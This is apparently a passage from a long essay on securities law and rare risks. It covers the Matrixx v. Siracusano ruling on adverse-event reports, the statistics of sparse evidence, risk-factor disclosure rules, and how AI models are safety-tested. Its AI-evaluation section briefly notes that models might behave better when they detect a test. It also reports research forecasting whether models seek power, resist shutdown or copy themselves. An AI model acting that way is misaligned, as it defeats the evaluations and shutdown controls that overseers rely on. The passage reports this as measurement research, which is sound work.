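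Two weeks after the broadcast, Matrixx announced that a panel of doctors and scientists had found too little evidence to determine whether zinc gluconate affects the sense of smell. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked how this fitted with Matrixx's phrase "completely unfounded". Hacker answered that a scientific claim either has support or doesn't, and this one had none. But the panel had not cleared the product, and an investor would treat an inconclusive finding very differently from a finding that the product had no effect on smell.

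### Three circuits with a cutoff

People who bought shares between October 22, 2003 and February 6, 2004 sued under Rule 10b-5. A federal judge in Arizona dismissed the case in 2005 because they had not alleged a statistically significant link between Zicam and anosmia, meaning more cases than chance would likely produce. The judge also refused to let them amend their complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge thought amending it would be futile unless Matrixx had known of a "definitive and statistically significant link" serious and frequent enough to affect its earnings.

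The judge took this approach from the Second Circuit's 1998 decision in *Carter-Wallace*. The company learned in January 1994 of a death linked to its drug Felbatol, and there had been ten by the time it told the public in August. The Second Circuit held that the company had no duty to disclose until the reports provided statistically significant evidence that the drug might be responsible. The Third Circuit gave the same reason in *Oran*, the case about weight-loss drugs and heart valves, and also found that the share price had not moved.

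The First Circuit repeated the rule in 2008, in a case about Biogen's drug Tysabri, but its endorsement of the cutoff did not affect the result. As Brecher notes, the court assumed that the facts were material and dismissed the suit because the investors had not adequately alleged intent.

In 2009 the Ninth Circuit revived the case against Matrixx. It reasoned that *Basic* had rejected treating any single fact as decisive for materiality, and that a judge should not settle a factual question about statistics before hearing evidence. With the circuits divided, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Matrixx's appeal.

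### From doctors to investors

Matrixx argued that investors can learn nothing reliable from reports of harm until there are enough of them to rule out chance. But at oral argument its lawyer, Hacker, conceded that doctors sometimes infer a cause without statistical significance, using considerations such as those the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965, and that investors could then sue. He insisted that no such considerations were present in this case.

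Justice Elena Kagan tested him with a hypothetical company whose only product was a contact lens solution. Hundreds of thousands of people use it safely, and ten go blind. Three of the ten had used it in only one eye, and went blind only in that eye. Kagan said nobody would call the ten cases statistically significant, but she would stop using the solution and sell the stock. Her example works because the untreated eye serves as a comparison, since both eyes were otherwise exposed to the same conditions.

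The Court ruled unanimously for the investors in March 2011. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion rejected the cutoff because it would "artificially exclude" information that investors would otherwise consider important. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarized her as reasoning that statistically significant evidence may be unobtainable when an injury is rare. Sotomayor also wrote that ethical considerations may prevent researchers from running a clinical trial to confirm a suspected link. Doctors and the FDA therefore also consider factors such as how soon the harm followed use, whether a causal link is biologically plausible and how serious the harm is. The FDA requires a warning label once it has reason to suspect a drug, even without proof that the drug caused the harm. Since doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, Sotomayor concluded, "it stands to reason that in certain cases reasonable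 investors would as well".

That conclusion can rest on either of two arguments. One is that investors should reason about causes as doctors do, though investors and regulators have different aims. As Justice Antonin Scalia remarked, the FDA acts in the public interest and doesn't make money by withdrawing a drug. It can be cautious about a product that probably works, while an investor who sells on every suspicion will often sell too cheaply.

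The other argument is that a suspicion can threaten a company's revenue whether or not it is correct, because the FDA can restrict a drug and customers can stop buying it on suspicion alone. This holds even if investors don't share the regulator's caution. Kagan made this point at oral argument, and I think it is much the stronger of the two. Hacker answered that a company with a handful of reports can't know whether the FDA will ever act, and that the FDA did not act against Zicam for another five years. But investors price uncertain events all the time, and under *Basic* an event need not be probable to be material.

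Any one Zicam user may have had only a tiny chance of losing their sense of smell, but the chance that Matrixx would lose its main product could be far higher. Suppose an investor in late 2003 thought there was a one-in-five chance that the link would prove real and end Zicam's sales. The expected loss would have been 14% of the company's total sales, even if the product harmed only one user in 100,000.

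### Source, content and context

Although Matrixx lost, the Court accepted part of its argument. Adverse events are routine for drug companies. The FDA received nearly 500,000 reports of them in 2009, according to the National Law Review, citing the opinion. Because people fall ill after taking medicine for many reasons, the Court held that the mere existence of such reports does not make them material. "Something more is needed", and it can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports".

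The Zicam reports came from three medical professionals who worked on smell and taste, or treated people who had lost them. One was about to address a professional society. Hacker objected that doctors are trained to recognize a condition and have no special skill in finding its cause. He was partly right, particularly about a doctor who has seen one patient. But specialists can at least tell anosmia from a blocked nose, and they know how often they normally see it, so they can notice an unusual cluster of cases that an anonymous caller could not detect.

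Several details in the reports suggested that Zicam was the cause. The 55-year-old man lost his sense of smell immediately after the burning began. Hirsch's patient had no cold, so a cold could not explain the loss of smell. The researchers also proposed that zinc damages the tissue, a mechanism supported by studies going back to the 1930s.

Each piece of evidence had a weakness. The older studies concerned zinc sulfate, which Matrixx called a different compound. Hacker said that the man on the poster had signs of lupus and was taking another nasal spray, and that either could cause anosmia. He also said that some of the zinc research had used catfish and turtles. At this stage, the investors only had to show that a link was plausible. These objections did not make the reports meaningless, though they might have persuaded a jury.

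The context was mostly commercial. Zicam provided most of Matrixx's revenue, and the company was forecasting rapid growth while it had information suggesting "a significant risk to its leading revenue-generating product", according to the summary of the ruling in Wisconsin Law Journal (2011). Zicam also relieved a minor illness that many other products could treat, and the Court thought customers would believe the risk of losing their sense of smell far outweighed the benefit. The same reports about the only treatment for a fatal cancer might have had little effect on its sales.

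Of the three, context probably connects the ruling most closely with *Basic*, because it includes the size of the possible loss. Justice Samuel Alito asked the investors' lawyer, David Frederick, about a drug that 10 million people had taken, five of whom had then fallen ill. Frederick thought this would probably not be enough by itself. He changed his answer when Scalia kept the number of reports the same but supposed that the drug was the company's only product. Frederick then said that five deaths from a product with easy substitutes might well be material.

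The evidence in the earlier valve company example is reasonably strong under this inquiry. The source is a pair of automatic log entries, which don't depend on a person who might exaggerate, though no expert has yet explained them. The content is an error that occurred twice in the dangerous direction, though a sensor may be the cause. The context is that the product earns most of the company's profit. But nobody at the chemical plants had been hurt, whereas the Zicam users had lost their sense of smell. The Court relaxed the standard of evidence for linking an injury to a product. It did not consider a company with near misses and no injuries, so anyone who relies on *Matrixx* for such a company is extending it by analogy.

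### How far the ruling went

Because the case had reached only the pleading stage, the Court never decided whether Zicam causes anosmia, the loss of smell. In Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011), David Kaye, a scholar of scientific evidence, warns against reading the opinion as a ruling on how to prove causation. The Court's remarks about causation helped explain why investors might worry. An investor had to show only that the reports threatened the product's future, whereas a Zicam user suing over anosmia would have to prove that the product caused it. Kaye thinks case reports could rarely prove that.

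The Court also did not require companies to publish every report they receive. Matrixx's problem was that the facts it left out made its forecasts and denials misleading. At the argument, Justice Stephen Breyer had worried that important warnings would disappear in "4,000 pages of small print", and the Court partly answered him by requiring something more than the existence of adverse event reports.

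The ruling may be narrower still for ordinary prescription drugs. Alito asked why a company should have to repeat adverse event reports that analysts can look up on the FDA's website. Zicam was a homeopathic product sold without FDA approval, and Frederick said that nobody had to report adverse events for such products until 2006. Matrixx's investors therefore had no public database to check. Under the total-mix test, a report that is already public should add less than one held only by the company, so the ruling applies most strongly to products whose failures nobody else records.

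The justices also left open how to treat a baseless rumor. Chief Justice John Roberts imagined a psychic whose announcement that Zicam causes a disease lowers the share price by 20%. Roberts thought a reasonable investor would worry about what thousands of unreasonable investors would do. Hacker replied that a company should not have to broadcast a false accusation to deny it. Frederick accepted that his own case depended on a scientifically plausible link, which Roberts called "a rather significant concession". The Court also relied on such a link in its opinion.

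Commentators disagreed about how much the decision had changed. HBW Insight (2011), a trade publication, thought that it lowered the threshold for disclosure. Arnold & Porter considered the case easy in some respects, since *Basic* had already rejected fixed cutoffs and the facts were bad for Matrixx, but feared that a company's good-faith judgment could still be challenged in hindsight. Brecher complained that "something more" was too vague to apply, and expected companies to protect themselves by disclosing too much. The D&O Diary's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement for Securities Suit Materiality* (2011) recommended "the judicious use of precautionary disclosure".

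The criticism is right that source, content and context have no assigned weights, like the nine factors in SAB 99. Two careful lawyers could disagree about six reports from one clinic. But a cutoff at statistical significance would have been less clear in practice than it sounds. Kaye points out that neither Matrixx nor the Court explained how to calculate significance from a collection of case reports, where the result depends on whom you compare the users with. A company could have picked the comparison that suited it.

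### What the company's own conduct implied

The investors also had to allege that Matrixx had acted with intent, which a 1995 statute makes harder than in most lawsuits. The facts in the complaint must support a strong inference of intent, one at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Matrixx argued that its managers could not have meant to deceive anyone about reports that were not statistically significant.

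The Court rejected this for much the same reasons as before. It then noted that the managers had hired a consultant, asked a researcher about animal studies and kept Zicam's name off the poster. In a passage that the investors' lawyers quote, the Court said that, "most significantly", Matrixx had suggested that studies had confirmed that Zicam does not cause anosmia, when it had conducted no studies on the question and the existing evidence couldn't settle it. The Court found that Matrixx was at least as likely to have kept quiet because it understood how the market would react as because it thought the reports were meaningless.

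This resembles the use of insiders' trades as evidence in *Texas Gulf*. Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether the two elements were really separate, since a company that hides a fact because it will move the price has more or less admitted that the fact is material. Frederick called them distinct but related. The overlap could discourage research, because if asking about animal studies helps to show that a company took a danger seriously, a cynical manager might decide not to ask. But Matrixx's failure to do any research also counted against it, because it had spoken as if the research existed. A company that investigated and described the results accurately would have little to fear from either part of the ruling.

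### How the case ended

The evidence on Zicam had changed by the time the Supreme Court ruled. In 2009 the FDA concluded that Zicam's nasal products might pose a serious risk and ordered Matrixx to take corrective action. It cited more than 130 reports of anosmia, few such reports for other widely used nasal cold remedies, and published evidence that zinc salts can damage the sense of smell in animals and people. In December 2010, Matrixx Initiatives (2010) announced that it would pay $15.5 million to settle with users who said they had lost their sense of smell or taste. About 2,100 people were eligible, or roughly $7,200 each if all took part.

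The investors' case went back to Arizona. A judge allowed them to sue as a class in February 2012, and that July Matrixx agreed to pay $4.5 million, according to Law360's *Siracusano, et al v. Matrixx Initiatives, et al*. No jury decided whether the reports were material. The FDA's findings don't prove that they were, because materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would have thought in 2003.

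A separate group, who had bought shares between 2007 and 2009, brought their own suit. Six months after the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge refused to dismiss it, and it also settled for $4.5 million, according to *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc*, an account by Saxena White, the law firm that represented the group.

### Later cases about drugs and devices

Courts soon had to decide whether *Matrixx* also helps a company advertise a benefit on thin evidence. A jury had convicted Scott Harkonen, a drug company executive, over a press release about a drug's effectiveness. He asked for a new trial, citing the government's argument in *Matrixx* that evidence can matter without statistical significance. The judge refused in April 2011. One reason, according to Schachtman Law's *The Matrixx Motion in U.S. v. Harkonen*, was that *Matrixx* concerned adverse events, where investors and the FDA would care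 about weaker evidence that did not demonstrate a cause. The distinction makes sense because saying that a drug might be dangerous is a much smaller claim than saying that it works.

The First Circuit applied the new approach in *Silverstrand Investments v. AMAG Pharmaceuticals* (2013). AMAG had sold shares in January 2010 without mentioning 23 reports of serious adverse events in patients who had taken Feraheme, an iron treatment for anemia on which the company's future largely depended. Investors sued under Section 11 of the 1933 Act. The court revived their claims because SEC rules require a prospectus to describe significant risks and known uncertainties, and the investors had plausibly alleged that the reports revealed both. Their case was easier to make than the one in *Matrixx* because they did not have to show intent and AMAG could not use its silence as a defense.

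When investors do have to show it, they often lose. Zimmer Holdings made a hip implant that a prominent American surgeon said was failing in his patients. The company suspected that surgeons were fitting it incorrectly, and in 2008 it suspended American sales to retrain them. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' fraud suit, reasoning that Zimmer's managers could honestly have blamed surgical technique, so the inference of fraud was not strong enough. Investors in the valve company would face the same difficulty, because its engineers can point to a faulty sensor as an innocent explanation.

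In October 2014, Biogen disclosed that a patient taking its multiple sclerosis drug Tecfidera had died of a rare brain infection. Shareholders alleged that its executives then misled them about how badly the death was hurting sales. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2017, again because the complaint did not support a strong enough inference of intent. Neither ruling relied on there being too few reports to matter, which would have been the obvious ground for dismissal in three circuits before 2011.

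*Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016) is the case that comes closest to involving a danger nobody has yet suffered. Arena was developing a weight-loss drug, lorcaserin, and told investors that animal studies supported its safety. It did not tell them that rats given the drug had developed tumors, or that the FDA had asked for regular updates on the study. Arena believed that the mechanism behind the tumors did not apply to humans. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed, reasoning that once Arena had cited animal studies in the drug's favor, it had to mention the one causing concern. The investors did not need to identify a patient with cancer, but they could point to an actual experiment, the FDA's questions about it, and a reassuring statement that omitted both.

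## What a handful of events can show

The Supreme Court held in *Matrixx* that a few reports of harm can matter to investors without being statistically significant. The Court did not explain how much investors should infer from them, and statisticians have since disagreed about that.

### Two false readings where chance predicts half of one

Suppose the valve company's engineers know from older equipment that bad sensors cause one false reading in every 12,000 shutdowns. Over 6,000 shutdowns, sensors alone would produce 0.5 false readings on average, but the company has had two.

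A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the software added nothing to this background rate. For rare, independent events, statisticians usually use the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average. With an average of 0.5, the probability of no false readings is 60.7% and the probability of one is 30.3%, which leaves about 9% for two or more. This 9% is the p-value. It is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the result is not statistically significant.

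The company can't conclude from this that its software works. The result would be statistically significant only if there were at least three false readings. If faulty software quadruples the background rate, 6,000 shutdowns will produce two false readings on average, and the chance of three or more is only 32%, so the test would probably miss the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 20,000 shutdowns. At the quadrupled rate, these would produce six or seven false readings on average, any of which could end in an explosion.

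An investor can instead compare how probable the observed readings are under each explanation. The probability of exactly two false readings is 27.1% at the fourfold rate and 7.6% at the background rate, so the evidence favors the fourfold rate by about 3.6 to 1. An investor who had put the chance of such a fault at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by 3.6, which raises the probability to about 28%.

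| False readings | p-value | Evidence for the fourfold rate | Chance of a fault, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5 to 1 against | 2% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.1 to 1 against | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.6 to 1 in favor | 28% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 14 to 1 in favor | 61% |

A 28% chance could easily change an investment decision, even though it is far from proof. If repairing the fault would cost $100 million, the two readings raise the expected cost from $10 million to about $28 million.

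The result depends heavily on the starting probability. An investor who began at 1% would end at only 3.5%. Starting low makes sense if the company watches for many kinds of fault. If it tracked 100 unrelated kinds, each averaging 0.5 events by chance, about nine would show two or more events even if nothing was wrong.

People who test AI systems get results like this too. *PresenceBench* (2026) evaluated how language models adapt to the user's state. Models failed on safety in 6 of 72 cases when they followed the policy that the benchmark treats as correct, and in 1 of 72 without it. The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers called the difference "hypothesis-generating" and did not claim that the policy made the models less safe. That is fair, but the 95% interval for the policy's effect ran from a failure rate 0.6 percentage points lower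 to one 15.7 points higher. Someone deciding whether to use the policy would have good reason to run more tests first.

### The dispute over the economists' brief

Readers can easily misread the 9% in the valve example as the chance that the software is fine. The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak made the same kind of mistake in a brief supporting the Matrixx investors. Ziliak's *Articles, essays, and interviews on statistical significance and law* gives the filing date as November 2010.

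They mainly argued that a fixed 5% cutoff does not account for the harm of missing a real danger. If the possible harm is terrible, they wrote, responsible people should pay attention to much weaker evidence. Their example was the painkiller Vioxx. A study had found more heart problems among its users, with a p-value of about 0.2, and the researchers had dismissed the difference as insignificant.

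McCloskey and Ziliak wrote that a p-value of 0.09 means "10-to-1 odds that the adverse effect is 'real'". David Kaye, the evidence scholar, objected in *The Transposition Fallacy in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) that they had confused two probabilities. A p-value is the chance of seeing such data if there is no effect, not the chance that there is no effect given the data.

Kaye's article for Bloomberg Law has a counterexample with the same p-value. A bag contains 99 coins that land tails 30% of the time and one coin with tails on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it twice and gets two tails. Each of the 99 coins would do this 9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.09. But in 1,000 repetitions, the person would draw the two-tailed coin about 10 times and get two tails from one of the others about 89 times. The odds are therefore about 9 to 1 against the two-tailed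 coin, whereas the economists' reasoning would put them at 10 to 1 in favor.

The coin flips still raise the chance of the two-tailed coin from 1% to about 10%. The p-value was 9% in both cases, but the flips favor the two-tailed coin by 11 to 1, while the two false readings favored a software fault by only 3.6 to 1. So a p-value does not even measure how strongly the evidence supports a particular explanation.

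The lawyer Nathan Schachtman attacked the brief more broadly in *The Matrixx Oversold*. He complained that the economists who wrote it called themselves statistics experts, that no statistical organization had joined them, and that the Court had not cited them. Their job titles have little bearing on whether they were right. Schachtman's better objection is to a statement on McCloskey's website, *“Statistical Significance” and the US Supreme Court* (2011), which said that the economists' view was now "the rule of law" and that significance is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving a scientific result. The Court had ruled only on what investors must allege. Two litigators, Summers and Newman (2011), pointed out that the ruling did not affect routine use of significance tests in employment discrimination cases or in calculating damages.

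The statistician Joseph Gastwirth took the Court's side in a 2012 article, "Statistical considerations support the Supreme Court's decision in Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano", listed on George Washington University's page *Joseph L. Gastwirth*. Kaye cites an earlier draft when explaining how one could test case reports for significance at all. One would treat Zicam users and a comparison group, such as users of other cold remedies, as random samples from larger populations, and compare how often people in each group lost their sense of smell.

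The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Kaye thought the Court had reached the right result and called the economists' point about terrible events "otherwise reasonable". Richard Lempert, reviewing the economists' earlier book, also approved of its central message that a statistically significant effect is not necessarily an important one. But the error in the brief matters in practice, because reading a p-value of 0.09 as 10-to-1 odds would make many false alarms look almost certain to be real.

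### Reports that people choose to send in

The valve company at least knows how many shutdowns its software has performed, and its logs record every false reading that an operator catches. A drug company has much worse data. The FDA's database contained more than 3 million adverse event reports by 2005 (FDLI Update, 2007), but reporting is mostly voluntary for patients and doctors.

Counts of such reports are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many people used the product or what share of those injured reported it. Suppose a million people use a nasal spray, and an average of ten would lose their sense of smell around that time anyway. The company receives 12 reports. If everyone affected reports it, chance alone would produce at least 12 reports 30% of the time. If only one in ten reports it, chance would produce one report on average, and the probability of 12 or more would be less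 than one in a billion.

Publicity, by contrast, can inflate the number of reports. After a television program links a product to an injury, users who had blamed the injury on their cold may report old cases, and doctors may start asking patients about the product. A sudden rise in reports may then be due more to the broadcast than to any change in the danger. Reports from before the publicity, such as those Matrixx had in 2003, are therefore more useful than one would expect from so few.

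Even a reliable comparison would not settle the cause. In *The Mattrix* (2011), Kaye notes that a significant difference between users and nonusers shows only that something other than chance is involved. For a cold remedy, the cold itself could explain the difference. The FDA's 2009 comparison with other nasal cold remedies helped account for this, because people using those remedies had colds too. It did less to account for the effect of publicity, which had focused on Zicam.

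Regulators therefore examine individual cases as well as counting them. They consider when the harm occurred and whether another illness or drug could explain it. They also check whether the harm faded when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient resumed it. This can be very persuasive evidence, but the check doesn't work for permanent injuries. Regulators also give more weight to conditions that hardly ever occur on their own. If chance would produce only 0.001 cases on average, the probability of two cases occurring by chance is about one in 2 million.

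The comparison between eyes in Justice Kagan's contact lens example is much weaker by this measure. If the solution were harmless and each eye were equally likely to fail, the chance that all three people who had treated only one eye would go blind in that eye would be one in eight.

Austin Bradford Hill's nine considerations include the strength of the association, its timing, its consistency across studies and whether larger doses do more harm. Hill did not intend them as strict rules. According to Kaye, he thought significance tests were useful mainly as a reminder of the effects chance can produce. The considerations require different kinds of data. Global Family Doctor's *Does intranasal zinc gluconate cause anosmia?* describes a study that applied them to 25 patients at a clinic in San Diego. Such cases can help establish how quickly the loss of smell followed use of the zinc gel. But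 all 25 patients had suddenly lost their sense of smell, so their cases can't show how many users had no trouble, and the researchers also had to draw on published work.

Courts want stronger evidence when an injured user sues. In 2008, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee recommended granting Matrixx's motion to exclude expert evidence in a Zicam user's case. The FDA acted against Zicam the following year. Schachtman's blog post *Matrixx Galvanized* describes the agency's standard as lower and precautionary.

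### A clean record

The most severe failures often have no cases to examine. Statisticians can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate using the rule of three. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

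The valve company has had no explosions in 6,000 shutdowns, so the upper limit on its explosion rate is 1 in 2,000 shutdowns. At 6,000 shutdowns a year, the clean record is compatible with three explosions a year. The record alone can't support a much lower figure, but the engineers could argue for one from their knowledge of the plant, since an explosion requires both a false reading and an operator who misses it.

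The gap is much larger for AI models with many users. If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. Over a billion uses, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard exact method gives a lower limit of zero when the sample contains no harmful output.

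Even these limits assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 100,000 variations on 300 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests. The limits can also be too low if a model behaves better when it detects a test, or if users try things that the developer never thought of.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no failures, suggests that a model is safer. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior. Kaur compares a more dangerous model with one that fails half as often, using 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If the models fail on 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 prompts, a clean result favors the safer model by about 14 to 1. If they fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a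 clean result favors it by only 1.3 to 1. If the more dangerous model fails on fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds in favor of the safer model.

Kaur also finds that at the 1-in-100 rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favor the safer model, because the more dangerous one would fail about five times in 520 prompts. At the 1-in-1,000 rate, one failure favors the more dangerous model by about 1.5 to 1. If testers can reproduce the failure, it also shows that the model is capable of failing this way, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

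Better tests can help more than additional ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack favors the safe model by 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. An attack that works equally often against both provides no evidence about which model the testers have. These percentages are hard to determine for a catastrophic failure, since testers have no collection of models that they know to be catastrophically unsafe.

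### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

A clean test can contain more information than the absence of failures. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that had not appeared in testing. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

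1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. Researchers can sample many answers or, for a particular answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The theory of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, this score should rise in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts grows.
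4. Fit the line and extend it. From 1,000 prompts, for example, the researchers can forecast the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

They tested this on requests for information about making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using several Claude models. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance so they could compare their forecasts with the actual riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

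The new method's average error across settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

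Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that a business might give the model, and forecast the highest probability that it would pick the bad answer. The new method's average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. The new method was only slightly better on questions where no instructions in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Its error there was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

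Overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking them against billions would have cost too much. Going from 100,000 tests to a billion uses is a ten-thousandfold increase, which is beyond that range. Each forecast also relied on only ten prompts, so an unusual test set could make it inaccurate. The test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

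Other researchers have tried to make rare failures easier to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, samples harmful answers from the altered model, and corrects for how much more often it produces them. If the altered model gives a certain answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of a harmful answer to a given prompt as low as around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of finding even one such answer in the same number of samples. The estimate may be too low if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original would.

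*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to predict, with a chosen reliability such as 90%, a minimum number of answers a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. A developer could use this to limit how many times people can repeat a risky prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), researchers searched 12 models for prompts that made them use extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how often this would happen under a reference set of prompts. They note that OpenAI's simulations of how people use its models lose precision when a behavior is rare enough.

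These methods could give a developer measured evidence of a danger before it harmed anyone, so investors would have more than an imagined disaster to judge by. But researchers must define a behavior before they can estimate how often it will occur, so the forecast will omit kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Researchers are also counting outputs rather than injuries. If a model gave 30,000 people instructions for making a poison, the number of deaths would depend on how many tried to use the instructions and succeeded, which testing the model with more prompts would not reveal.

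## When a material danger must be disclosed

A company can have strong evidence of a serious danger and still be free to say nothing about it. In a footnote to *Basic*, the Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to disclose. Shareholders sued Basic for denying its merger talks, but it could lawfully have refused to discuss them, because the Court generally treats "no comment" as silence too.

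A duty to disclose can come from an SEC rule, from insiders' trading (as in *Texas Gulf*), or from what the company has already said.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie*, the case about the fuel-oil storage company, the Supreme Court used the example of a child who eats a whole cake to distinguish half-truths from pure omissions. The child tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he tells them nothing. The Court's other example of a half-truth was a seller who mentions two new roads that may run near a property but not a third that might cut through it.

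The Court rejected the Macquarie shareholders' argument that a report omitting a known trend implies that the trend does not exist. The shareholders reasoned that investors know the SEC's Item 303 requires companies to describe such trends, and many readers probably do draw that inference. But the Court said this would turn every missing disclosure into a half-truth, even though Rule 10b-5(b) applies only to "statements made". The shareholders also warned that companies would gain broad immunity for fraudulent omissions, to which the Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and the SEC can still enforce its own rules.

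In *Macquarie*, the Court left open how much a company must say about a subject before omitting a related fact makes its statement a half-truth. Suppose the valve company's annual report explains how its software carries out emergency shutdowns but says nothing about reliability. A shareholder could argue that describing a safety product implies that it works. The company would answer that it had described the product without vouching for it. The Court also didn't decide whether two other clauses of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions.

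### Prospectuses

Companies have much less freedom to stay silent when they sell new shares. Under Section 11, the company is liable for omitting a required material fact even if the omission was an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers ordinarily do not have to show that they relied on the prospectus, but they must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023).

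For rare disasters, the most important disclosure rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Until 2020 it asked for the "most significant" factors. Item 105 sets no minimum probability, so it could cover a 1-in-200 chance of ruin. Item 303 probably would not, because it covers an uncertainty only if it is reasonably likely to have a material effect. Item 105 also discourages generic warnings, such as a statement that software can fail.

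Section 11 does less to deter companies from hiding rare dangers than its strictness suggests, because buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue. If a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, it has about a 1.5% chance of happening within three years. So a company that hides the danger will probably never face a claim over that prospectus, unless the truth comes out in some other way. Under Rule 10b-5, investors have up to five years from the violation, which raises the chance to only about 2.5%. But a company starts a new period each time it sells more shares or repeats the misleading statement.

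### Proposals to cut risk factors

The SEC may soon let most companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal from May, would require them only from "large accelerated filers". These are companies that have been filing reports for at least five years and whose outside investors have held at least $2 billion of their shares in two consecutive years. About 81% of companies would be exempt, up from about 44% now.

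The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a fact sheet on the proposal, reports that the companies outside the group account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. That figure covers only companies that are already listed, and the SEC hopes that lower costs will encourage more to go public. The five-year wait applies to newcomers of any size, so a company that listed at a value of $500 billion could omit risk factors from its regular reports for its first five years. The SEC asked for comments on whether the very largest newcomers need that long.

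Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, opposed adopting the proposal in its current form in a letter to the SEC. He wrote that Congress had designed reduced disclosure as a temporary on-ramp for growing companies, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default for any company that stayed below the new threshold. The SEC had apparently not adopted the proposal by early December.

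The exemption would not apply to prospectuses. In regular reports, though, the exemption and *Macquarie* together could discourage companies from disclosing risks. Leaving out risk factors would be at most a pure omission, while including them voluntarily would give investors a statement to sue over. Many companies would still have a reason to include them, because a 1995 statute protects forecasts and other forward-looking statements that are accompanied by meaningful warnings. This safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings.

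Companies use risk factors as a legal defense, which helps explain their length. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended risk factors to annual reports. He and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long lists by requiring a summary of any over 15 pages, but many companies kept the long list and added the summary.

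Atkins suggested a common list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters. A company could refer to this list instead of writing its own. He also suggested protecting companies from liability for failing to mention how they might be affected by publicized events that are likely to affect most companies. Neither idea would excuse the valve company from disclosing its fault, which is neither public nor common.

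### Warning of what has already happened

A company can mislead investors if its risk factors describe a past event as a future possibility. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has developed this rule furthest, beginning with a case about Google.

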